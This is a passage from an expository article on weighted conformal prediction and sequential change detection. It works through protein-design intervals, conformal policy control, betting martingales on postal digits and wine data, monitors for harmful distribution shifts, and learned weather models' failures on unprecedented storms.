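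With 99 calibration proteins at a ratio of 1 each and a design at a ratio of 12, the ratios add up to 111. The design holds 12/111 of the total, or 10.8%, which exceeds the permitted miss rate of 10%. The calibration proteins hold the other 89.2%, so the sum does not reach 90% even when it includes the largest calibration error, and the interval is infinite.

| Ratio of the new protein | Its share | Error used for the interval |
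|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 90th smallest |
| 5 | 4.8% | 94th smallest |
| 10 | 9.2% | 99th smallest (the largest) |
| 11 | 10.0% | 99th smallest (the largest) |
| 12 | 10.8% | none; the interval is infinite |

The interval widens a little as the ratio rises, until it reaches the largest error in the calibration set, and then it jumps to infinity. An infinite interval means that the calibration set has too few proteins like the design to support a 90% claim, not that the prediction is wrong. With a target of 80%, the same design would get a finite interval based on the 89th smallest error. With 999 calibration proteins instead of 99, its 90% interval would also be finite, based on the 910th smallest error, close to the 900th used for an ordinary protein. The explored region in this sense depends on the coverage the engineer asks for and the size of the calibration set, as well as where the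 data lie.

### Glowing proteins and a search that depends on its own data

Splitting the data is wasteful when there are only about a hundred measurements. *Full conformal prediction* avoids this by using every measured protein for both fitting and calibration. But the measured proteins then also determine where the search goes, so the design is no longer independent of the calibration data. Fannjiang and her co-authors named this situation *feedback covariate shift*. (Splitting avoids the difficulty, because the engineer fixes the model, and with it the search, before looking at the calibration set.)

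Their method tests possible values for the design's fitness one at a time. For each value $y$, it temporarily adds the design to the data with fitness $y$. It then leaves out each protein in turn, refits the model to the rest, and computes the refitted model's error on the left-out protein and the probability that a search guided by that model would have proposed that protein. This probability gives the likelihood ratio used to weight the error. The interval includes $y$ if the design's error is not unusually large among the weighted errors.

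With 96 measured proteins and 111 trial values, this requires fitting 97 × 111 = 10,767 models for a single design. For a regularized linear model, whose predictions change linearly with $y$, a shortcut reduces the number to 97.

To test the method, Fannjiang and colleagues needed designs whose true fitness they could look up. Two fluorescent proteins differ at 13 positions, and an earlier laboratory experiment had measured the brightness of all $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ combinations of the two, at a blue and a red wavelength. Fannjiang and colleagues drew 96, 192 or 384 of these at random as training data and fitted a linear model with a term for each position and each pair of positions. They then drew a design with probability

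$$\tilde p(x) \propto e^{\lambda \mu(x)}.$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how hard the search optimizes. At $\lambda = 0$ every variant is equally likely. Each extra unit of predicted fitness makes a variant 7.4 times as likely at $\lambda = 2$ and 403 times as likely at $\lambda = 6$. Most variants have a blue fitness below 0.5, but at $\lambda = 4$ and above, many designs reached about 1.5.

Over 2,000 repetitions of each setting, coverage for blue fluorescence stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. The theory guarantees at least 90% coverage, so the widths of the intervals are more informative. The intervals widened as $\lambda$ rose and narrowed with more training data. With 96 training proteins at $\lambda = 4$, and with 96 or 192 at $\lambda = 6$, many intervals contained every fitness value in the dataset. The trial values ran only from 0 to 2.2, so an interval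 this wide corresponds to an infinite one.

The red data show how an engineer might use the interval widths to decide how hard to optimize. The average predicted fitness kept rising with $\lambda$, but above $\lambda = 2$ the intervals widened so fast that fewer of them lay entirely above the fitness of one of the two parent proteins. Optimizing harder than that therefore produced fewer designs that the engineer could confidently call improvements over that parent.

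### Infinite intervals for a virus shell

The second test had far more data and concerned the shell of the adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies often use to carry genes into cells. Many altered shells fail to assemble around their cargo. The dataset contained fitness measurements for 8,552,729 gene sequences that varied the shell at seven neighbouring positions, where 1.28 billion combinations of amino acids are possible. Fannjiang and colleagues trained a neural network on all but a million of the measurements. They used 10,000 of the rest for calibration and selected designs from the other 990,000, with $\lambda$ from 1 to 7.

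Coverage was very close to 90% at every setting. Hardly any intervals were infinite up to $\lambda = 4$, but the share rose to more than 17% at $\lambda = 7$. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest a $\lambda$ of 4 or 5 as a reasonable compromise between high predicted fitness and certainty. The result for $\lambda = 7$ rests on few designs because, although there were 500 repetitions, each could yield fewer than ten designs at that setting.

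They used a randomized version of the method, which includes some borderline values only part of the time so that coverage is exactly 90% rather than at least 90%. A design whose share exceeds 10% gets an infinite interval only some of the time, so the 17% is a low estimate of how many designs exceeded that limit.

Finite intervals, which raise no alarm, can also contain the true value less than 90% of the time, because infinite intervals always contain it and so raise the average. If 17% of intervals are infinite and overall coverage is 90%, the finite ones have a coverage of only (90 − 17)/83, or about 88%. If half were infinite, the finite ones could have a coverage of 80% without violating the guarantee. The 90% guarantee therefore does not apply to the designs that remain after an engineer discards those with infinite intervals.

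### When the ratio is unknown or extreme

In both tests, unlike in most uses of conformal prediction, the designers knew the two distributions. Laboratories often create training proteins by random changes with known probabilities, and the engineer chooses the rule that produces the designs. That rule has to include some randomness. If the search always returned the single variant with the highest prediction, that variant would have a ratio of 8,192 in the fluorescence data and every other variant a ratio of 0. Unless that variant was in the calibration set, every calibration error would have zero weight and the interval would always be infinite.

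The two distributions must also overlap. If the original sampling could never have produced a design, $p(x)$ is 0 and the ratio is undefined. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) show in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that computing the weights slightly differently gives such a design the whole weight. Its prediction set then contains every possible value, which is sensible for a point entirely outside the sampled range.

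Overlap can be nearly useless when there are many inputs. Suppose the training inputs are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the search shifts the mean of each by 0.2. A typical design with $d$ inputs then has a ratio of $e^{0.02d}$, which is 1.06 for 3 inputs but about 163,000 for 600. In the second case, a finite 90% interval for a typical design would require well over a million calibration points. The alarm would go off for nearly every design the search produced, even though each input's mean had shifted by only a fifth of a standard deviation and the model might still predict the designs well. The protein tests varied only 13 and 7 positions, so they do not cover this situation.

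When the distributions are unknown, a user can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish training inputs from designs. With equal numbers of each, the ratio is $c/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the classifier's probability that $x$ is a design. In the example with 99 calibration proteins, a probability of 0.91 gives a ratio of 10.1 and a finite interval, while 0.92 gives 11.5 and an infinite one. Small classifier errors can therefore trigger or suppress the warning. Such errors are likely far from the training data, because the classifier must estimate how rare training inputs are in a region where it has seen none.

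In *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023) tested how replacing exact ratios with a classifier's estimates affects coverage. They drew training and test inputs from two normal distributions with different centres and used 64 training points and a target coverage of 87.5%. Over 32 repetitions, the replacement had little effect. But the inputs had only three dimensions, so the test is weak evidence about settings where the ratios become extreme.

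Their main experiments ran Bayesian optimization on two standard test functions with 20 inputs, Levy and Ackley, starting from data in one randomly chosen corner region of the input space. An ordinary Gaussian process had reasonable coverage on held-out points from the training data, but its coverage varied widely on the points the search chose. The booster's validation runs had the same weakness.

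Stanton and colleagues built conformal sets into the search, so that it preferred points whose share of the weight stayed within the permitted miss rate. They set this rate to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ data points, giving a coverage target of 80% with 25 points and 90% with 100. Coverage on the chosen points followed the target closely, and the search found about equally good solutions. Because the search depends on the estimated ratios and the ratios depend on where the search goes, they start with every ratio at 1 and update the two in turn. They had no formal guarantee for data that the search itself had collected, so the good coverage is an experimental result. It may not carry over to a search that, unlike theirs, doesn't avoid large shifts.

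### Several rounds of design

Engineers usually measure their designs, add the results to the data and search again. After a few rounds, the data come from a series of searches, each of which depended on earlier results, and the correction for one round is no longer enough.

The 2024 paper by Prinster and colleagues proves that conformal prediction can in principle handle this and every other case in which the data have a joint probability density $f$. The reasoning about proteins $a$ and $b$ extends directly. Take the $n+1$ data points without their order, and consider every order in which they could have arrived. The weight of point $i$ is the total probability of the orders that put it last, divided by the total for all orders:

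$$w_i = \frac{F_i}{F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_{n+1}},$$

where $F_i$ is the sum of $f$ over all the orders that put point $i$ last. Exchangeability makes all the orders equally likely, so every weight is $1/(n+1)$ and nobody has to know $f$. Without it, the user must know $f$ well enough to compare the orders. A hundred points also have about $10^{158}$ orders. The theorem moves the difficulty from whether a valid set exists to whether anyone can compute it.

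For repeated design, the unknown relation between sequence and fitness cancels out of the formula, leaving only the known search rules. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights using only the most recent few rounds. They tested this on the fluorescence data, starting from 32 proteins and searching hard ($\lambda = 8$). Their method kept coverage at the target over five rounds, including the second to fourth, where the one-round correction fell short. In a ten-round test with a neural network and 32 proteins each for training and calibration, looking back three or four rounds was enough to keep coverage at the target, though some of the intervals were infinite.

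Intervals became infinite when a new point's share exceeded the permitted miss rate, $\alpha$, so Prinster and colleagues also tried to prevent this in advance by capping the function that made some points more likely than others. They set the cap at the highest level that kept every possible new point's share below $\alpha$. If all 99 calibration points have a weight of 1, the cap for a 90% target is just under 11. In tests on four datasets, where a search chose the most uncertain points for 70 steps, the cap removed every infinite interval without reducing coverage. The model's test error sometimes fell more slowly at first because the search had to stay closer to familiar data, but the cap loosened as data accumulated.

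### Setting the limit from a tolerated failure rate

A cap of this kind keeps the intervals finite, but many engineers care more about how many designs fail outright, for instance because cells cannot produce the protein. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, March 2026) lets the user state a tolerated failure rate and derives the limit on the search from it. A *policy* here is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, such as proposing a particular sequence. The user needs a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose failure rate is already acceptable, and an optimized policy $\pi$, which is expected to perform better but has not been tested.

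The method combines the two by capping their likelihood ratio at a number $\beta$:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a) \propto \min\big(\pi(a),\, \beta\,\pi_0(a)\big).$$

Suppose the safe policy proposes three designs with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the optimized policy proposes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With $\beta = 2$, the capped values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 after rescaling to sum to 1. The third design is now four times as likely as under the safe policy, instead of seven times. A small enough $\beta$ gives the safe policy, and a large enough one gives the optimized policy.

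To choose $\beta$, the program starts from the safe end and raises it step by step. At each step it reweights the past designs by how likely the new policy is to propose them, and computes the weighted share of failures. It counts the next design as a failure too, with the largest weight that any design could have. The program stops before this share exceeds the tolerated rate. For example, if 10 of 99 past designs failed and all 99 have a weight of 1, a tolerance of 20% allows the next design a weight of up to 12.25.

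Choosing $\beta$ from the same data that justify it can bias the result, so the guarantee includes an allowance for this. The expected failure rate is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerated rate and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ changes, in relative terms, when one past example replaces another. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the bound is 0.24. The theorem assumes exact weights, but these are too slow to compute, so the experiments used approximations. The bound is also an average over situations and calibration data, like the coverage guarantee, so it cannot certify that a particular design will work.

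Prinster and colleagues first tested the method on a Gaussian process that selected its own training examples from three tabular datasets, in which they had marked some examples as forbidden. The method kept violations at the 20% target while the model's error fell, and in some cases the final error was lower than without the method.

A harder test used synthetic functions that imitate the design of biological sequences. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, each from an alphabet of 32, and learned from the scores over several rounds. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. When the limit on that share was set above 60%, the search did slightly better than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. A laboratory that could tolerate only a few failed designs would need a much lower limit,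 and therefore a more cautious search.

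## Postal digits and alarms for a changing stream of inputs

Unlike a protein engineer who sets the search rule, someone who runs a deployed model usually doesn't know how new inputs will differ from the old data. Inputs arrive one after another, and their distribution can change without notice. A standard test case is the US Postal Service (USPS) dataset, which has 9,298 images of handwritten digits from real zip codes. Each image has 16 × 16 = 256 pixel values. The first 7,291 images are used for training and the last 2,007 for testing. Both sets contain the same ten digits, but their distributions differ.

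In *Testing randomness*, Vovk (2019) went through the digits in their original order and updated a test of exchangeability after each one. The test ranks each new digit by strangeness, then bets on the ranks.

### Ranking a new input

The rank takes the form of a *conformal p-value*. Given $n$ calibration inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a score $s$ that is higher for stranger inputs, the p-value of a new input $x$ is

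$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

As with the protein errors, exchangeability makes all $n+1$ places in the ranking equally likely, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. With 99 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/100, which goes to any input stranger than all of them. A photograph of a cat would therefore get the same p-value as a 7 only slightly stranger than all 99.

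Vovk's score divides the distance to the nearest image with the same label by the distance to the nearest image with a different label, so a 4 that looks more like the 9s than the other 4s gets a high score. Vovk compared each digit with all the digits so far, rather than with a fixed calibration set, and broke ties at random. If the digits are exchangeable, the resulting p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

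### A bet against "nothing has changed"

A *test martingale* turns the p-values into a running measure of evidence. The measure is the capital of an imaginary bettor who starts with 1 and bets that something has changed. Before each input the bettor chooses a *betting function* $f$, and the next p-value $p$ multiplies the capital by $f(p)$. The function must never be negative and must average 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, so the bettor gains nothing on average while the p-values are evenly distributed.

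*Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) describes a common family of bets, $f(p) = \varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$. With $\varepsilon = ½$ this is $½p^{-1/2}$, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise a capital of 1 to 125, and ten of 0.64 would then reduce it to about 1.1.

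*Ville's inequality* states how unlikely a large capital is if nothing has changed:

$$P(\text{the capital ever reaches } C) \le \frac{1}{C}.$$

To see why, suppose the bettor starts with a capital of 1 and stops on reaching 100. In a fair game, the average final capital cannot exceed 1. If the chance of reaching 100 is $q$, that average is at least $100q$, so $q$ is at most 1%, however long the game lasts. By contrast, raising an alarm at every p-value of 0.01 or less would produce at least one false alarm in 300 familiar inputs with a probability of about 95%.

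On the postal digits, Vovk's bettor ended with a capital of $4.71 \times 10^{18}$. It mixed many values of $\varepsilon$, moved capital towards those that had done well, and skipped some bets. A plain average over $\varepsilon$ ended with $2.18 \times 10^{10}$, which is still overwhelming evidence against exchangeability. When Vovk shuffled the digits first, which makes them exchangeable, the first bettor ended with 0.0142.

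The evidence was already strong after about 2,400 digits, and Vovk judged that retraining a digit classifier would be desirable at that point. That point is well inside the training part, so the difference between the two parts cannot fully explain the evidence.

Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, distinguished *label shift*, in which some digits become more common and others rarer, from *concept shift*, in which the same digit starts to look different, perhaps because of a new scanner. To test for concept shift alone, Vovk ranked each image only among earlier images with the same label. The capital reached about $10^{10}$ and began to climb only in the test part. A second test, which gave every image the average score of its class, ended with even more capital than the original test. The changing mix of digits is therefore enough to explain the original alarm, but the digits'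 appearance also seems to have changed in the test part, which Vovk considers the more dangerous change for a classifier.

### Flagging single inputs

A large capital means that the stream has changed, but it doesn't show which inputs are new. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) therefore recommends martingales for detecting changes in a process, not as a replacement for screening individual inputs.

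When novel inputs are rare, most flags raised in screening are false. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of familiar inputs among those flagged. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and flags the first $k$ inputs. The false discovery rate is then at most $\pi_0\alpha$, where $\pi_0$ is the share of inputs that are familiar. If $\alpha$ is 10% and 900 of 1,000 inputs are familiar, at most 9% of the flags are false on average (a batch without flags counts as 0%).

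This requires a large calibration set. With 1,000 inputs and $\alpha$ at 10%, the procedure can flag $k$ inputs only if the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $k/10{,}000$. Since 99 calibration inputs allow no p-value below 0.01, $k$ must be at least 100, so the procedure flags either at least 100 inputs or none. With 9,999 calibration inputs, it can flag a single input that is stranger than all of them.

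The p-values also depend on one another because they share the same calibration data. The chance that a familiar input is stranger than all 99 calibration inputs is 1/100. If that happens, the chance that the next familiar input is also stranger than all 99 rises to 2/101, because the calibration set now seems likely to be short of strange examples. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds under this dependence. But Fisher's test, a popular way to combine p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers, can raise too many false alarms. With large samples and three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, its false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 71%.

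These guarantees hold on average over calibration sets, but most users have only one. Flagging every input with a p-value of 0.01 from 99 calibration inputs gives 1% false alarms on average, but the rate exceeds 2% for about one calibration set in seven. Bates and colleagues therefore also provide adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment makes outliers harder to detect because it raises p-values, for example from 0.025 to about 0.038 with 1,000 calibration inputs.

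### The same guarantee, but very different delays

Ville's inequality holds for any score and any permitted bet, so it gives no information about whether or how soon a real change will raise an alarm. Even a score that is the same for every input, which would never detect anything, meets the formal requirements, as Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) points out in *Betting on Moments*.

The choice of bet can greatly affect the result. Fedorova and colleagues compared two betting strategies on the same p-values from a set of satellite images. One averaged over the $\varepsilon$ family, which wins only on small p-values, and the other estimated the distribution of past p-values and bet on its peaks. After 1,000 images, the first strategy's capital was 0.013 and the second's was $3.74 \times 10^{15}$.

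The score can matter just as much. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched the stream to red wines. They set the alarm at a capital of 100 and counted the red wines that passed before it went off:

| Score | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training wine | 29 |
| Signed error of a neural network | 55 |
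| Signed error of a random forest | 70 |
| Absolute error of a random forest | 222 |
| Absolute error of a support vector machine | 720 |

With the last score, at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm within 1,000 red wines. Absolute errors omit direction. If a model used to be 1 too high as often as 1 too low, and is now always 1 too high, its absolute error hasn't changed. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a similar limitation in a test that compares the distributions of scores.

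A better betting strategy helped less on the wine data. In Hallberg Szabadváry's version of the experiment, betting on the spread of the p-values as well as their average cut the median delay from 86 to 83 at a threshold of 100, and from 165 to 141 at a threshold of a million. The switch in the wine data raised the typical prediction error from 0.49 to 0.81 quality points.

Because each input becomes a single rank, the limit on false alarms holds for inputs of any dimension. The difficulty in high dimensions is finding a score that detects the change. If a classifier's features for airplanes match those for cats, a stream of airplanes will produce ordinary p-values.

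A score too weak for single inputs can still work on a stream, because the evidence accumulates. Confidence scores achieved an AUROC of about 0.6 on ImageNet-OOD. If the density of the novel inputs' p-values falls in a straight line from 1.6 at $p = 0$ to 0.4 at $p = 1$, which gives an AUROC of 0.6, the best betting function is the density itself. It multiplies the capital by about 1.06 per novel input, so the capital reaches 100 after roughly 75 novel inputs. If only one input in ten is novel, even the best bet takes about 7,700 inputs to reach 100.

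A monitor can also learn what to look for as it runs. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) applies this approach to generative AI, and its tests include data from an AI scribe in clinical use. The adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

### A change after thousands of quiet inputs

A bettor who used $½p^{-1/2}$ on every input would typically lose money while nothing changes. After 100 familiar inputs, about $4 \times 10^{-9}$ of the starting capital would be left, and the bettor would have to recover the loss before raising an alarm. The CUSUM procedure avoids this by raising an alarm when the capital has grown $c$-fold since its lowest point. Its guarantee is weaker, because at least $c$ inputs pass on average before the first false alarm, but a false alarm may be certain to come eventually.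 *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) recommends Ville's stricter standard where false alarms have unacceptably serious consequences, and the average-delay standard where users can tolerate an occasional one.

When each input is compared with all earlier ones, inputs of a new kind gradually fill the comparison set after a change and stop looking strange. Vovk and colleagues saw this in some of their wine runs, where the capital stopped growing. A fixed reference set prevents this but brings back the dependence that Bates and colleagues studied, so a bettor can profit from chance errors in the set even when nothing has changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reuses one reference set and acknowledges that its false-alarm limit is therefore unproved. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift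 Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) restores the guarantee by betting against the corrected chances, such as the 2/101 above.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, build on a different solution, which charges a fee on every bet. In its simplest form, the bettor can expect to profit only if the average p-value differs from ½ by more than

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

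where $n$ is the size of the reference set and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the reference set is too unrepresentative for the guarantee to hold. For a $\delta$ of 5%, $\epsilon$ is 0.14 with 99 reference inputs and 0.04 with 1,000. The weak score above gives novel inputs an average p-value of 0.4, so 99 reference inputs would be too few to detect even a completely novel stream. With an alarm at a capital of 100, the overall chance of a false alarm is just under 6%, because the 5% risk adds to the usual 1%.

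Liu and colleagues divide the initial capital among many bettors who each start at a different time, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing to earlier bets. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs before the change, and they prove that no method with the same kind of guarantee can do better in general. On synthetic data and corrupted ImageNet photographs, their method detected changes two to five times faster than earlier martingales when the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 inputs.

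### Alarms for harmful changes only

Many changes do no harm. If a hospital starts to see younger patients and its model predicts well for the young, the model doesn't need retraining, but an ordinary martingale may still raise an alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two monitors to avoid this. The first tracks only the inputs. When its capital passes a set level, a classifier starts estimating likelihood ratios, as in the protein case. The second monitor ranks the model's errors and, once these ratios are available, weights the calibration errors by them.

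An alarm from the second monitor means the new mix of inputs does not explain the errors. Either the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, or the inputs have shifted too far for the weights to correct. If the first monitor has not raised an alarm, a changed relation is the more likely cause.

In a test on US medical spending, the researchers shifted the inputs after 500 cases without pushing the coverage of the model's 90% intervals below the target. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. The weighted martingale also raised no alarm when CIFAR-10 photographs were mildly brightened, but it did when 70% of the photographs were severely brightened.

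For harmful changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, they compared the average delay with that of a method that tracks coverage directly. Both methods had a false-alarm limit of 1% over the whole run:

| Data | Weighted martingale | Direct tracking of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

Ordinary martingales were about as fast as weighted ones, so ignoring harmless shifts cost almost no speed in these tests. But the false-alarm limit assumes that the estimated ratios are correct, and bad estimates can cause an alarm when the model is working well. (The general theorem behind the method also lacked a necessary assumption until the researchers found the gap with the help of Claude Opus 5. The assumption holds in the setting they tested, so the results stand.)

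*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests directly whether performance has fallen too far, and again limits false alarms. The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) checks whether a model's stated probabilities still match the outcomes. It detected one partial shift in 96.2% of runs, after an average of 1,919 inputs. However, it can also raise an alarm when the probabilities become more accurate.

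WATCH's second monitor needs the true outcome for every input, and outcomes often arrive late or never. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies large pretrained models for tabular data, proves that the loss of accuracy depends on how many inputs move into the region where the model makes mistakes. No statistic computed without labels can measure this, so the paper raises an alarm only if the model's confidence has also dropped. On average, this condition increased the share of harmless shifts that raised no alarm from 50% to 83%, but reduced the share of harmful shifts detected from 80% to 77%. It made no difference for a set of bank marketing records, where a harmless shift made the model's confidence drop sharply and the monitor avoided a false alarm only 23% of the time.

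## Weather models facing storms stronger than any in their training data

Weather forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right, so monitors that need true outcomes have plenty of data. But a storm warning has to come before the outcome is known, so it must rely on the current state of the atmosphere or on the forecast itself. Both can look ordinary before an unprecedented storm.

### Ordinary weather before an extraordinary storm

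A learned weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state a few hours later. Each prediction becomes the next input until the forecast reaches the day of interest. FourCastNet, an early learned model, describes the atmosphere by 20 quantities on a grid of about a million points, so each input has about 20 million numbers. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Physics-based models also forecast step by step, but by solving the equations of atmospheric motion.

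The atmosphere is chaotic, so two almost identical starting states can lead to very different weather. Hakim and Agrawal (*Gray Swan Factory*, 2026) looked for small changes to the starting state that would turn an ordinary hurricane into a *gray swan*, an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They used NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with learned corrections, and started its forecast two days before Hurricane Fiona reached Canada in 2022. A program adjusted the starting state 1,000 times to deepen the storm predicted off the US coast, with a penalty for large changes.

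The unaltered forecast had a storm near Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hectopascals (hPa; lower means stronger). In the altered forecast, the storm turned west towards the US coast and reached 919 hPa. Hurricane Sandy, which took a similar path in 2012, reached 940 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal tried 1,000 random changes of about the same size, and none produced a similar result. A detector that measures only how far a starting state is from ordinary weather would therefore probably give the dangerous state about the same score as the harmless ones.

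The 919 hPa figure is uncertain because the model's grid was too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core (a finer version gave 929 hPa). The storm also depended on a mass of cold air that, a day and a half into the forecast, was about as cold as any measured over Virginia at that time of year. Checking the later forecast states might detect this unusually cold air, even if checking the starting state found nothing.

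### Training without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They deleted from the training data every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the hurricane scale. For comparison, they trained one version on the full data and another with a random quarter deleted but all the strong cyclones kept. Each version consisted of five networks with different random starts.

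The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each version made 5,100 forecasts, using 51 slightly different starting states per storm. The version trained without strong cyclones barely got below 980 hPa, in effect forecasting a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all its forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for five days, while almost all the forecasts from the other two versions fell below 970 hPa.

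None of the forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones reached the lowest pressure that occurred. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable. The other versions forecast the same storms fairly well, so the failure was not just due to the storms being hard to predict. As with the carbon potentials, separately trained networks gave similar but wrong answers.

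Sun and colleagues plot the middle half of the forecasts but do not measure whether the spread was wider for unfamiliar storms than for familiar ones. They also shrank the differences between starting states to a tenth of their usual size, so the experiment is not a fair test of whether a normal ensemble would have spread out.

Other checks would have missed the problem too. All three versions did about equally well on global weather, on the paths of the strong cyclones and on the strength of weak ones. A range check would flag a forecast that starts with the tropical pressure already below 988 hPa, where the version trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storm would weaken. It would not flag a forecast that starts a day before the storm crosses that limit, because the starting state is still within range. Checking every later step, as in the atomic simulations, would help little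 because the forecast stays close to storms in the training data.

A check that pooled the whole world would not count the same 988 hPa as new, because the training data still contained many storms below that pressure outside the tropics. But those storms did not help the model forecast stronger tropical cyclones. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour.

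Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, the model still forecast that every test storm in that basin would intensify, and it forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. These forecasts were generally worse than those from the model trained on all the data, but they were about as good for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms.

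### Dubai's rain in 2024

A model can appear to extrapolate at one location because it has learned from storms elsewhere. In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, according to ERA5. The highest value for that area in the training data of three learned models was 33 mm. Two of them, GraphCast and AIFS, still predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, while the third, FuXi, predicted about 25 mm.

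Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, distinguish two explanations for how a model could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data for that region. In *extrapolation*, the model learns from weaker storms in the same region. In *translocation*, it learns from storms of the same kind elsewhere that were at least as strong, and the training data contained many of these.

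To find out which explanation applied, the researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data, in which no storm of this kind outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 mm in 12 hours. The prediction for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although the model still predicted the winds and pressures correctly. This is good evidence that the original forecast depended on storms elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because besides leaving out heavy rain, the altered data taught the model that powerful storms bring only 30 mm.

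GraphCast also predicted only 30 to 60 mm of rain for five storms that brought at least 90 mm, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. This is partly because these models tend to smooth out small, intense features. A prediction that is too low therefore doesn't prove that a model has left its explored region.

In Dubai's storm, pressure, wind and humidity were each within their local ranges, but the combination of strong southerly wind and moist air was unprecedented there. Checking each variable's range separately would therefore miss the storm, while checking that combination could flag it. Sun and colleagues studied only single forecasts, so their results do not show whether the spread of an ensemble would have indicated unusual uncertainty.

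### Why errors grow with the size of a record

A handful of storms are too few to show how learned models behave in general. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) covers every case in 2020 in which a land grid cell broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. There were 162,751 such cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind.

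This is a box test for each grid cell. It would be useless as a global alarm because an average of 222 cells broke a heat record at each twice-daily reading.

Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The learned models generally did better across all weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather exceeded the old record, as if their predictions were capped near that record. HRES's errors grew much less. The learned models also predicted too few records.

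Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that even an ideal forecast could show this pattern. These learned models aim to predict the average of all the outcomes that are still possible, and record days are days on which the outcome was far from average. Suppose the predictable part of a day's temperature has a standard deviation of $a$ and the unpredictable part a standard deviation of $b$, both normally distributed. Among days that end up $y$ degrees above normal, a perfect forecast of the average is too low by

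$$\frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2}\,y$$

on average. If $a$ is 3°C and $b$ is 1°C, the shortfall is 0.8°C on days 8°C above normal and 1.2°C on days 12°C above normal. The error grows in a straight line without any failure to extrapolate. A forecast of the average also varies less than the weather does, so it will predict too few records.

But this does not explain why HRES did better. If HRES were a random draw from the same possible outcomes, its average shortfall on those days would be just as large.

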